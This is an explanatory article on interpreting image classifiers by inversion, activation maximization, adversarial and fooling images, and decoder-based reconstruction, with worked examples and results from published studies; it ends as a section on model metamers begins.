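# Interpreting image classifiers by inverting them, finding what excites their units, and testing nearby images

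## What an image classifier computes, and three ways to question it

An image classifier is a network that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "bell pepper". Its designers choose the arithmetic, and a training procedure sets the millions of numbers used in it, adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on labelled photographs. A trained classifier can therefore label new photographs well without anyone, including its designers, knowing what a given number inside it stands for.

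Researchers developed three ways of studying a trained classifier between 2009 and 2015. The first is to reconstruct an image from a class label, or from the numbers a photograph produces somewhere inside the network. The second is to find the images that most excite a single component. The third is to change an image slightly and see where the internal numbers and the predicted label change.

### From pixels to class scores

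Researchers in this area often use two collections of images, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in small images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier only has to map 784 variables to one of ten digits (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020, *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*). ImageNet is a far larger collection of labelled photographs. Its standard subset has 1,000 classes, with over a million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). That subset comes from the yearly contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The network researchers most often examined is AlexNet, which has 60 million weights and took about a week to train on two graphics processors (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton,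 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) studies a copy of AlexNet that takes in an image as 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or about 155,000 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each a small block of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch is bright under the positive weights and dark under the negative ones, so a filter with a band of positive weights beside a band of negative ones responds to an edge. The network slides the filter across the image without changing its weights, and the sums form a map of where the pattern occurs. This operation is called convolution, which is why such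 networks are called convolutional.

The next step, rectification, replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. Without a non-linear step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum of the pixels. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small window of a map, which makes the result less sensitive to where in the window the pattern fell. AlexNet pools after its first, second and fifth convolutional layers. Later filters take the maps below them as input instead of the pixels, so they depend on wider regions of the image. A filter in AlexNet's first convolutional layer covers a region 11 pixels across, compared with 51 in the second and 163 in the fifth.

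Three fully connected layers follow the five convolutional ones. Each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below, again with rectification except in the last layer. The first two have 4,096 outputs each, and the last has 1,000, which are the class scores. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that scores of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A class's probability can rise because its own score went up or because the other scores went down. This matters when studying one particular class, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the scores instead of the probabilities.

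### The gradient with respect to the pixels

A unit is one output of a layer. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel, which applies the same filter at every position. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image or, for a channel, one number per position. For example, AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 384 channels with 13 by 13 positions each, so it outputs 64,896 numbers. A layer's representation of an image is all of the layer's activations for that image.

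The classifier is a differentiable function from pixels to scores, and training depends on this. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output towards the input, to compute how fast the error changes with each weight, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. The methods described here keep the trained weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute how fast a chosen output changes with each pixel. These rates form the gradient of the output with respect to the image. The gradient is the same size as the image and takes a single backward pass to compute.

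Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient to approximate the class score near a given image as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The weights are the entries of the gradient at that image, so a small change affects the score most at the pixels with the largest entries.

The gradient also gives a direction in which to change the image. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image raises the chosen output slightly, and researchers can repeat this step by recomputing the gradient at each new image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that this loop closely resembles training, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Much of the work on interpreting image classifiers varies the loop by changing the quantity to raise or lower, the starting image, or the constraints on the image.

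### The three questions

Inverting a classifier means searching for an image that matches a given label or representation. When the researcher starts from a label, the only target is a score, such as the one for "ostrich", and the search may end at any image that makes it high. The resulting picture represents the class rather than a particular photograph, so there is no original to compare it with. To start from a representation, the researcher feeds a photograph to the network, records the activations at some layer, and then uses only those activations to search for an image that reproduces them. Where the result differs from the original photograph, the layer may have failed to record something, though the search itself may also have gone wrong.

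Mahendran and Vedaldi expected more than one image to produce the same representation. Their network takes in about 155,000 numbers and its last layer outputs 1,000, so a great many images must share any given set of scores. They therefore computed several reconstructions from a single representation. The differences between these reconstructions show the layer's invariances, which are the changes to an image that don't affect its representation.

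One way to question a classifier is to ask which image most excites a given unit, which can be anywhere in the network. Such an image is called the unit's preferred stimulus. We can look for one by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those that produce the highest activation. We can also generate one by following the gradient of the activation, which is called activation maximization. If the unit is a class score, activation maximization is the same computation as inverting a label.

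*What happens close to this image?* This search starts from a real photograph and has to stay near it. It may test how stable the activations are when the object shifts or turns, or whether a small change alters the label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. Images changed in this way, too slightly for a person to notice, are called adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues observe that gradient ascent on a class score can easily produce one if it starts from a photograph instead of random pixels.

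### Where the questions came from

Researchers were looking for images that excite a cell long before image classifiers existed. In 1958 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in a cat's visual cortex while showing the animal light and dark spots, but the cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts how, after hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell went off "like a machine gun" over the loudspeaker. Cells of this kind turned out to respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) published their recordings in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*. The term "preferred stimulus" comes from this tradition, and so does the problem that an experimenter who works through a stock of images can only discover responses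 to what the stock contains.

Inversion began with Williams (1986), *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*. Williams observed that a network relates an input, a set of weights and an output, and that any two can be used to solve for the third. Running the network forwards solves for the output, and training solves for the weights. Carrying the error back to the input units, with the weights frozen, solves for the input. Williams trained a tiny network to pronounce seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was, won) through a three-letter window, then ran it in reverse by presenting phonemes and adjusting the letters, typically over 50 small steps. In the tests that presented phonemes one after another, the vowel's sound alone did not determine its spelling, but the correct letter was clearly favoured once the next phoneme was presented.

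Williams conceded that the network was small and the problems simple, but had already identified the difficulty that later work on images had to deal with. Inversion is underdetermined because many inputs fit the same output, so one must either specify several outputs at once or accept the solution nearest to some starting point. Linden and Kindermann (1989) arrived at the method independently and extended it to arbitrary continuous networks in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. They also found that the answer depends on where the search starts.

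Their experiments included handwritten digits. Linden (1992) recalled these in a newsgroup message headed *Re: Network Inversion*, and added that inversion easily produces counterexamples very near the boundary between two classes. A person could label them correctly and add them to the training set, which would move the boundary. This resembles later searches for nearby errors, although Linden presented it as a training aid.

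In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in Montreal used gradient ascent to synthesise inputs for hidden units and named the technique activation maximization. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classes in 2013, the same year Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet layer by layer in 2014, and they acknowledge that their algorithm resembles those of the 1980s. The older work lacked networks of this size. It also lacked an image prior, which is a penalty, constraint or generative model that keeps the synthesised picture close to natural images.

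### One linear score, three answers

A two-pixel image is enough to show how the three searches relate. Let the pixel values be *a* and *b*, measured from the average so that they can be negative. The classifier computes one score, 3*a* + 4*b*, and gives the image the label if the score is positive. The weight vector, (3, 4), is also the gradient of the score at every image. The image (1, 0.5) scores 3 + 2 = 5.

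Without a restriction, no image excites this score the most, because doubling an image doubles its score. We therefore subtract half the image's squared length and maximise 3*a* + 4*b* − ½(*a*² + *b*²). The derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* are 3 − *a* and 4 − *b*, and setting them to zero gives the image (3, 4).

For inversion, suppose we know only the original image's score, 5. Every image on the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 5 has that score. The shortest of them is (0.6, 0.8). The original differs from it by (0.4, −0.3), which contributes 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 to the score, so no method could recover that difference from the score alone.

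The shortest change that lowers the score of (1, 0.5) to 0, where the label is lost, is (−0.6, −0.8). The nearby search therefore removes exactly the part of the image that inversion recovered. The remaining image, (0.4, −0.3), is the part that inversion could not recover.

All three answers lie along the weight vector, (3, 4). Moving in that direction changes the score fastest for a given distance, and moving at right angles to it doesn't change the score, so a search that keeps length small stays on that line. For one linear score, the three methods are equivalent, and they are roundabout because anyone can read the weights directly. The same example shows why a representation can reveal more about an image than a label can. If we add a second unit that computes *a* − *b*, which is 0.5 for the original image, the two equations have only one solution, (1, 0.5).

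A single layer of rectification is enough to make the answers differ. Suppose the score is max(0, 3*a*) + max(0, 4*b*), so that the image (1, −0.5) scores 3. The second term is zero at this image, so the gradient is (3, 0), and the shortest change that brings the score to zero is (−1, 0). The nearby search therefore changes only *a*, while the other two methods still give images along (3, 4). The best image under the length penalty is (3, 4) itself, and the shortest image scoring 3 is (0.36, 0.48). The starting point now matters as well. Small gradient steps on the penalised score lead from (1, −0.5) towards (3, 0) and never reach (3, 4), because only the penalty changes *b* while it is negative, and the penalty moves it towards zero but not past it.

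AlexNet has about 650,000 neurons. Nearly all of them are rectified, so they act as switches, and max pooling adds more. The gradient depends on how these switches are set, so it differs between a photograph of a bus and a blank image. A search that stays near the photograph depends on the network's effective weights there, while a search for a unit's preferred stimulus can pass through many switch settings and end far from any photograph. Inverting a layer requires matching thousands of activations at once, whereas the other two methods may involve only one or two scores.

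The starting point and the image prior determine whatever the chosen outputs leave open. In the two-pixel example, the prior was a preference for short images, which was enough to pick out one answer. With 155,000 pixel values, the outputs leave far more open. Nguyen and colleagues show a search with no prior that starts from random pixels and ends at an image that a copy of AlexNet labels "bell pepper", although a person can recognise nothing in it.

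## Generating an image from a class label

A search with no image prior can produce a picture nobody recognises, so methods for inverting a label differ mainly in what they add to the class score. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues added only a penalty on the image's squared length and obtained pictures in which people could make out parts of the class. As far as they knew, they were the first to do this with a classifier trained on ImageNet. Earlier researchers had applied activation maximization to networks trained without labels. One group needed a separate set of labelled images to match units to classes, a step that is unnecessary with a classifier because each output already has a class name.

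### Maximising the score

For a class *c*, the method searches for an image *I* that maximises

*S*(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖²

where *S*(*I*) is the score of class *c*, ‖*I*‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network, a narrower relative of AlexNet, on photographs from which they had subtracted the average training image. A pixel value of zero therefore means "average", and the search starts from an image of zeros. Each step adds a small multiple of the score's gradient and shrinks the image slightly towards zero. At the end, they add the average training image back to get a picture that people can look at.

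With λ = ½, this search led to (3, 4) in the two-pixel example. It stops where the gradient of the score equals 2λ*I*, so each pixel differs from its average in proportion to its effect on the score at that image. A pixel with no effect ends up at its average colour. In a non-linear network, many images can satisfy the stopping condition, and the search finds only one.

The penalty is a very weak image prior. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret it as a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on the average image, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the squared distance from its centre. Shuffling the pixel values of a mean-subtracted image leaves the penalty unchanged, so the prior does not make a smooth green patch more probable than green speckles.

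Even so, parts of objects appear in the 2013 pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) mention dog faces, cup handles, and fox ears repeated across the image. Simonyan and colleagues note that a single picture captures different aspects of a class's appearance. Neither the score nor the penalty requires a picture to contain one object from one viewpoint, so the search can keep adding ears wherever they raise the score.

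### Score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the softmax probability, but the results were less visually prominent, as they had expected. With the earlier scores of 5, 3 and 1, lowering the second score to 1 raises the first class's probability from 0.867 to 0.965, although its own score hasn't changed. Maximising the probability can therefore remove evidence for other classes instead of adding evidence for the chosen one.

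The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues offers another explanation. The gradient of a class's probability equals that probability times the difference between the gradient of the class's score and the probability-weighted average of all the score gradients. If the starting image gives 1,000 classes roughly equal probabilities, the multiplier is about 0.001 and each step barely changes the image. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the multiplier but keeps the difference, which still depends on the other classes. The survey reports that this version works well, so the other classes may not have caused the poor results in 2013.

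Whether we maximise a class's score or its log-probability also affects what the picture means. Maximising the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, shows what raises that score, but the image is likely to strongly activate "impala" as well, and the impala's score may even end up higher. Maximising the log-probability discourages features that the two animals share, so the picture tends to show what separates the hartebeest from the other 999 classes.

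### Dumbbells with arms

Two years later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used a stronger prior in the Google blog post *Inceptionism*. It required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They started from random noise and reported that the search didn't work very well without this constraint. Their pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

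Class images are useful here because accuracy on photographs would not reveal the problem if the test photographs also had arms in them. The images suggest that arms raise the dumbbell score, but they don't show whether the classifier would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor. Editing photographs can test that. The 2019 survey describes such a test on a network that writes captions. Images synthesised to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" contained branches but no birds, and when the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph, the caption still mentioned one.

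### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

A high score from a classifier doesn't guarantee that people can recognise the image. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to generate recognisable images for their 2014 paper, but they mostly got what they called fooling images, which people can't recognise but a classifier labels with near certainty. They made these images with evolutionary algorithms and with gradient ascent.

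The evolutionary search uses no gradients. It keeps the best image found so far for every class, picks one at random, mutates it and runs the result through the classifier. If the mutated image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image. In one version, the mutations change pixel values independently, starting from random noise. In the other, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, using functions such as sines and Gaussians, and the mutations change this network. The resulting images have symmetries and repeated patterns. This second encoding can also produce recognisable objects. People had already evolved some with it by choosing images by eye on a website called Picbreeder.

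For a classifier trained on MNIST digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like handwritten digits. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, images with independently mutated pixels reached a median confidence of only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The same network's median confidence on real validation photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly, so confidence alone could not have separated the fooling images from photographs.

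Gradient ascent gave the same result more directly. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise and followed the gradient of the softmax probability until the probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a squared-length penalty made them more recognisable and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, but some images were clearer. How recognisable a class image is therefore depends heavily on the prior, and the images people find most convincing may not be the ones the classifier scores highest.

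To explain this, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the classifier learns to divide images among classes, and that the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part occupied by photographs of that class. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region but far from any photograph. This kind of classifier also doesn't estimate how likely an image is to occur, so it can't lower its confidence when an image is unusual. The softmax makes the problem worse because it depends only on differences between scores. If the other 999 classes are tied, a lead of about 16 points gives the top class a probability of 99.99%, even if the image doesn't resemble anything.

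The fooling images do contain features of their target classes. The one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, "baseball" has red stitching on white, and "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, confidence often fell a little. They took this as a sign that networks learn low- and middle-level features rather than the overall structure of objects. I would be cautious about that inference because photographs with dozens of fox ears hardly occur in training. A network that had learned how a fox is put together might still not have learned to lower the score for extra ears.

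Networks share some of these features, but others are specific to the network a fooling image was made for. When the researchers trained the same architecture twice from different random weights, the second network gave the same top label to about 64% of the images evolved for the first, but both networks were at least 99% confident on only about 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images.

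Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training set as a separate class, retrained the network, and evolved new images. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this made no lasting difference. On ImageNet, the median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new class, because it had learned to detect the image generator's style, which is easier than learning what a starfish looks like.

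A class image shows one combination of features that is sufficient for a high score. Separate evolutionary runs produced fooling images with different combinations for the same class, and none needed to include everything a typical member of the class has. It is therefore too strong to say, as Simonyan and colleagues did, that their pictures visualise the notion of a class captured by the network.

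### Matching stored statistics

Researchers responded with stronger priors, many designed for studying hidden units and some trained on photographs. A prior trained on photographs can add realistic detail that the classifier never learned. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem with DeepInversion, a method that takes the extra information from the classifier itself.

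The method relies on batch normalisation, a type of layer found in most convolutional networks after AlexNet. During training, the layer rescales each channel using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both numbers, which remain in the finished network and summarise how strongly each channel responded to the training photographs.

DeepInversion starts with a batch of random-noise images and assigns each a class. It then changes the pixels to reduce the sum of three terms:

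- a classification loss, which falls as the probability of the assigned class rises
- penalties on the squared length of the image and on differences between neighbouring pixels
- the distance, at every layer, between the batch's channel means and variances and the stored ones

Yin and colleagues measured how much each term contributed on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They trained a new "student" network only on synthesised images, with the original classifier's outputs as targets, and tested it on real photographs. The original classifier's accuracy was 95.4%. A student trained on images made with only the classification loss reached 13.6%, barely above chance. Adding the pixel penalties raised this to 30.0%, and adding the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%.

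They also made ImageNet pictures with one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on four others. When the pictures were made with the pixel penalties alone, the other networks assigned the intended class to between 7% and 28% of them. Adding the stored statistics raised this to between 80% and 94%. Architectures agree far less on fooling images, so these pictures depend much less on the quirks of a single network.

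The stored statistics pool all the classes, so they don't record which features belong to a bear. The detailed bear heads in the pictures must therefore come from the classifier's weights, through the class score. The statistics limit the search to images that activate each layer about as much as photographs do. The student with 13.6% accuracy shows that the class score alone doesn't do this, even though all the information was in the same network.

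The pictures also have rather similar colours and backgrounds, often plain green for grass or blue for ocean, but the cause is less clear. Yin and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have kept only the information that distinguishes classes, or that starting every image from the same kind of noise may have caused the similarity. They also found that the style changes with the optimisation settings. A plain green background is therefore weak evidence about how the classifier represents grass.

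The method also doesn't carry over directly to vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and have no batch normalisation. Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, invert these networks with a classification loss and a smoothness penalty, mainly to make training data for other models. They found that the search can put class features almost anywhere. When they kept only a fixed region at the top of an image for the class "bee", that region had no recognisable content after 2,000 steps but showed a clear bee by 4,000. An object's position in such an image may therefore reflect where the search was allowed to work.

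### Optimising at many resolutions

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) keep the same target but change how the search represents the image. They enlarge components with resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224 to full size, add them together to form the image, and adjust all of them at once. A final function keeps the pixel values within their permitted range.

Suppose that one value in a coarse component controls a block of 100 pixels. If brightening any of these pixels raises the target by one unit, the gradient for the coarse value is 100. If brightening half of them raises the target and brightening the other half lowers it equally, the gradient is zero. Broad changes therefore grow quickly, while fine speckle can grow only through the high-resolution components. The scheme doesn't exclude fooling images, because the full-resolution component can still produce practically any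 image, but it makes the search more likely to reach a different kind of image first.

Fort and Whitaker applied this to CLIP models, which don't have a fixed list of classes. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors and is trained to make the vectors of matching pairs similar. As the target, they used the vector of a phrase such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". At each of 100 steps, they averaged gradients over 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image and over three CLIP models.

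Their comparison keeps the target fixed and adds one part of the method at a time. Optimising the pixels directly gives noise-like patterns. Adding shifts, noise and several models introduces some structure, but the picture becomes coherent only with the multi-resolution components. They conclude that models trained to discriminate contain rich generative knowledge. The volcano must come from CLIP, because a sum of resolutions contains no information about volcanoes. The smooth shading and the natural balance of coarse and fine detail may come more from the multi-resolution scheme, which favours them for any target.

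CLIP's score also seems to depend on written words, not only on the look of objects. Fort and Whitaker had to steer the search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" because it otherwise produced pictures with the requested content spelled out in letters. Some CLIP models were particularly bad generators for no obvious reason, and no complete theory explains why the method avoids noise-like solutions. Fort and Whitaker suspect that robust classifiers, which keep their label under small worst-case changes to an image, may be better at generation.

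### Faces from names

When each class is a single person, a class image can threaten that person's privacy. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, trained classifiers on black-and-white photographs of 40 people, using seven photographs of each person for training and three for validation. Their attack starts with a name and an image of all zeros, then follows the gradient to change the image so that the classifier gives that name a higher probability.

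Paid workers then looked at each reconstruction and had to pick the matching person from five photographs or say that none matched. For the simplest classifier, workers were right 75% of the time overall, and they identified the person up to 87% of the time when the person was present. Guessing would have given just under 20%. The most skilled workers reached about 95%. Two classifiers with hidden layers made fewer errors on photographs but gave worse reconstructions, one a faint outline of a face and the other a blur.

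The simplest classifier yields clear faces because it has no hidden layers. Each person's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. A training step on someone's photograph adds a multiple of that photograph to the person's weights and subtracts multiples of it from everyone else's. Apart from their initial values, the weights are therefore blends of the training photographs, and following the gradient from a blank image produces such a blend. Hidden layers remove this direct link between the training photographs and the generated image.

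The attack lets someone who has only the classifier and a person's name learn what that person looks like, but it doesn't recover a particular training photograph. The photographs that workers matched came from the validation set, so their success measures likeness to the person, which even a blend of seven photographs can achieve. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) likewise notes that inversion yields an average of the features that characterise a class, which resembles an individual only if all the class's images show that individual. The same method applied to a CIFAR-10 classifier gave unrecognisable images, at best vaguely similar to the average truck.

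The search method caused part of that failure, since DeepInversion later produced recognisable cats and horses from a CIFAR-10 classifier. *The Secret Revealer* also describes earlier inversions of even simple neural networks as unconvincing, and introduces an attack that uses a generative model and succeeds on deep networks. A better search may recover more from the same weights, so a blurred reconstruction is poor evidence that a classifier has retained little about a face.

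## Reconstructing an image from a layer's activations

A layer's activations usually constrain the search for an image far more than a class label does. Researchers have mostly inverted activations by searching for an image that produces the same ones, or by training a second network to turn them into pixels. On AlexNet, results from the two methods seemed to conflict on whether the deepest layers keep an object's colour and position.

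### Searching for matching activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi write Φ(*x*) for the representation of an image *x* at the chosen layer and Φ₀ for the representation of the original photograph. They search for the image that minimises

‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ Σ|*xᵢ*|⁶ + λ₂ *V*(*x*)

The first term, the feature-matching loss, is the squared distance between the two representations divided by the squared length of Φ₀. The division puts the loss on the same scale for layers with large and small activations.

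The second term keeps pixel values, measured from the average image, within their usual range. Because of the sixth power, doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64, so the term barely affects ordinary values but strongly discourages extreme ones.

The third term, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel, it adds the squared differences from the neighbours to the right and below, raises the sum to the power β/2, and totals the results over the image. If brightness rises by 10 along a row, a single jump of 10 and ten steps of 1 both add 10 to the penalty when β = 1. When β = 2, the single jump adds 100, while the ten steps add 10 in total.

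The choice of β matters because AlexNet samples the image at spaced positions. With β = 1, the search produced isolated spikes at those positions, since a sharp change around a single point has a short boundary and so adds little to the penalty. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but also blurred real edges.

The search starts from random noise, so the photograph influences the result only through Φ₀. Each step moves the image along a running total of gradients, in which the weight of older gradients is multiplied by 0.9 per step. After a few hundred steps, Mahendran and Vedaldi cut the step size tenfold and continue until the image settles.

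### Errors at each layer

They inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet validation photographs. They measured error as the distance between the representations of the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between the representations of two different photographs. An error of 8.5% therefore means the reconstruction is about a twelfth as far from the original as another photograph typically is. They tried three strengths of the total-variation penalty, each ten times the previous one.

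| Layer | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st convolutional | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| 3rd convolutional | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| 5th convolutional | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| 1st fully connected | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| 2nd fully connected | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Class scores | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

The class scores have the lowest errors in the table, but their reconstructions look least like the originals. The error measures how well the search matched the activations, not how well it recovered the photograph. Matching only 1,000 scores is easy with so many pixels to adjust.

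Reconstructions from the first few layers match the photograph almost exactly. They remain faithful through all the convolutional layers but become increasingly fuzzy. The fully connected layers produce arrangements of parts that are similar but not identical to those in the photograph. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo shows several flamingos, or pieces of flamingo, at different positions and sizes. Even for an abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class, reconstructions from every layer contain recognisable traces of the original.

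The pictures depend on the penalty as well as the layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the weak penalty for the early layers and the strong one from the fifth convolutional layer onwards, partly by judging which pictures looked meaningful. Some of the change from layer to layer therefore comes from a hundredfold increase in smoothing. When they used a much weaker penalty at the deep layers, the activations still matched very well, but the pictures barely resembled natural images.

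Inverting only part of a layer can show what that part contributes. AlexNet's early filters form two groups that operate separately for the first several layers. Reconstructions from one group contain mostly smooth areas of colour, and those from the other contain fine detail in brightness, although nobody designed the groups to differ in this way. In some cases, reconstructions from the central five-by-five positions of a layer also covered a much smaller region than the filters could in principle respond to.

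Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, tested whether errors of 10% or 20% are small enough for the reconstructions to be meaningful. For most layers, with a suitable penalty, the network gave more than 80% of the reconstructions the same label as the original image. They also ran the search from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. Except under the strongest penalty, the errors varied very little between starts. This suggests that the different reconstructions are about equally good solutions and that their differences reflect real invariances.

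In one study, 13 people compared reconstructions made with no, weak or strong regularisation and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least some regularisation at every layer tested, and strong regularisation at the deepest. This supports using regularisation to make pictures that people can read, but it doesn't show that the preferred pictures are closer to what the network computes.

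The 2016 paper also inverted VGG-VD-16, a deeper network with smaller filters. In reconstructions from its second fully connected layer, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph, and the patches of an abstract painting were about 70% larger. The positions, edges and colours of the patches differed in every reconstruction, but the overall texture stayed the same.

### Training a decoder

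In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) left AlexNet fixed and trained a separate decoder for each layer. The decoder for the 1,000 class scores passes them through three fully connected layers, arranges the result as a four-by-four grid, and doubles the grid's width and height five times to produce a 128-by-128-pixel image. Training on ImageNet photographs adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the original pixels. Once trained, the decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for the search.

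The ideal decoder under squared error returns the average of all natural images that could have produced the representation, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a certain pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in three quarters of the photographs with a given representation and 0.1 in the rest. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 0.7, even if the pixel has that value in none of the photographs. The average is blurred only where the possible images differ, so the blur shows which details the representation doesn't determine.

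Decoders for the convolutional layers returned images close to the originals, with less fine detail at each successive layer. The pixel error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Decoders could still recover the colours and the rough positions of large objects, even from the class scores.

To find out how much of the loss came from training AlexNet to classify, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet and the decoder together as autoencoders, letting AlexNet's weights change to help the reconstruction. The autoencoders recovered images almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer, so that layer can evidently hold more detail than AlexNet keeps in it. Their images from the fully connected layers were blurred, but much less than those decoded from the original AlexNet.

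In the first two fully connected layers, nearly all the information the decoder could recover was in which units were active, rather than in their exact values. Replacing every non-zero activation with the same positive constant hardly changed the reconstruction, especially in the first of these layers, whereas setting a random half of the activations to zero degraded it more. The autoencoders did not encode images this way, and small disturbances to their activations spoiled the reconstructions.

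A decoder can also supply information that the representation lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on HOG, an older hand-designed representation of edge directions, which they computed from greyscale photographs. The decoders still often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, because they had learned their usual colours. Correct colours in a reconstruction from AlexNet therefore don't prove that AlexNet recorded them.

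A test with an apple avoids this problem. The researchers took a photograph of a red apple, shifted its hue to make green and blue versions, and reconstructed all three from the class scores. Each reconstruction had the right colour. A decoder relying only on what apples usually look like would have no basis for making one blue, so the colour must have affected the scores.

They then repeated the reconstruction twice, once keeping only the five largest class scores and setting the other 995 to zero, and once setting only the five largest to zero. Removing the top five made little difference, so most of the recoverable information lay in the scores of classes to which the network gave almost no probability. One possible reason is that a colour or background slightly changes the scores of hundreds of classes at once, and a decoder can combine these small changes.

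### The dispute over colour and position

Dosovitskiy and Brox compared their reconstructions with those of Mahendran and Vedaldi and concluded that, in the higher layers, the search completely loses colour and position while the decoder preserves them. The two methods answer different questions, as the two-pixel classifier can show, so this difference does not make one simply better than the other.

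If the score is 3*a* + 4*b*, the original image (1, 0.5) and the shortest match, (0.6, 0.8), both score 5. Suppose that in every photograph the second pixel is exactly half as bright as the first. A decoder trained on such photographs learns to respond to a score of 5 with (1, 0.5), the original image. Mahendran and Vedaldi measure error by the score, so both answers have zero error. Dosovitskiy and Brox measure it in pixels, which gives the decoder an error of zero and the shortest match an error of 0.5.

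The score alone doesn't determine the second pixel, but the decoder recovers it because, in photographs, that pixel goes together with something the score does determine. In the same way, colour may be predictable from AlexNet's class scores for ordinary photographs even though other images with different colours produce nearly the same scores. The search can end at one of those other images because its prior favours only moderate pixel values and smoothness, not a blue sky over a green one.

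Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that the feature-space measure is appropriate because they are studying invariances and do not need to recover the original image. They object that a decoder's average may hide the variety of images that share a representation. This objection is fair when an object could be in several places, because the decoder would show it as one blur. The decoder is better suited to estimating what someone who knows the activations could infer about an ordinary photograph.

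The searches also don't reach a perfect match, which may explain part of the disagreement. If colour changes hundreds of class scores slightly, a reconstruction with an 8.5% error could have missed those changes. Comparing that error with the distance between the representations of the red and green apples would show whether this is plausible.

### Different images with the same activations

Colour scientists call two lights metamers if they differ physically but look the same because they produce the same response in the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them (*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, 2023).

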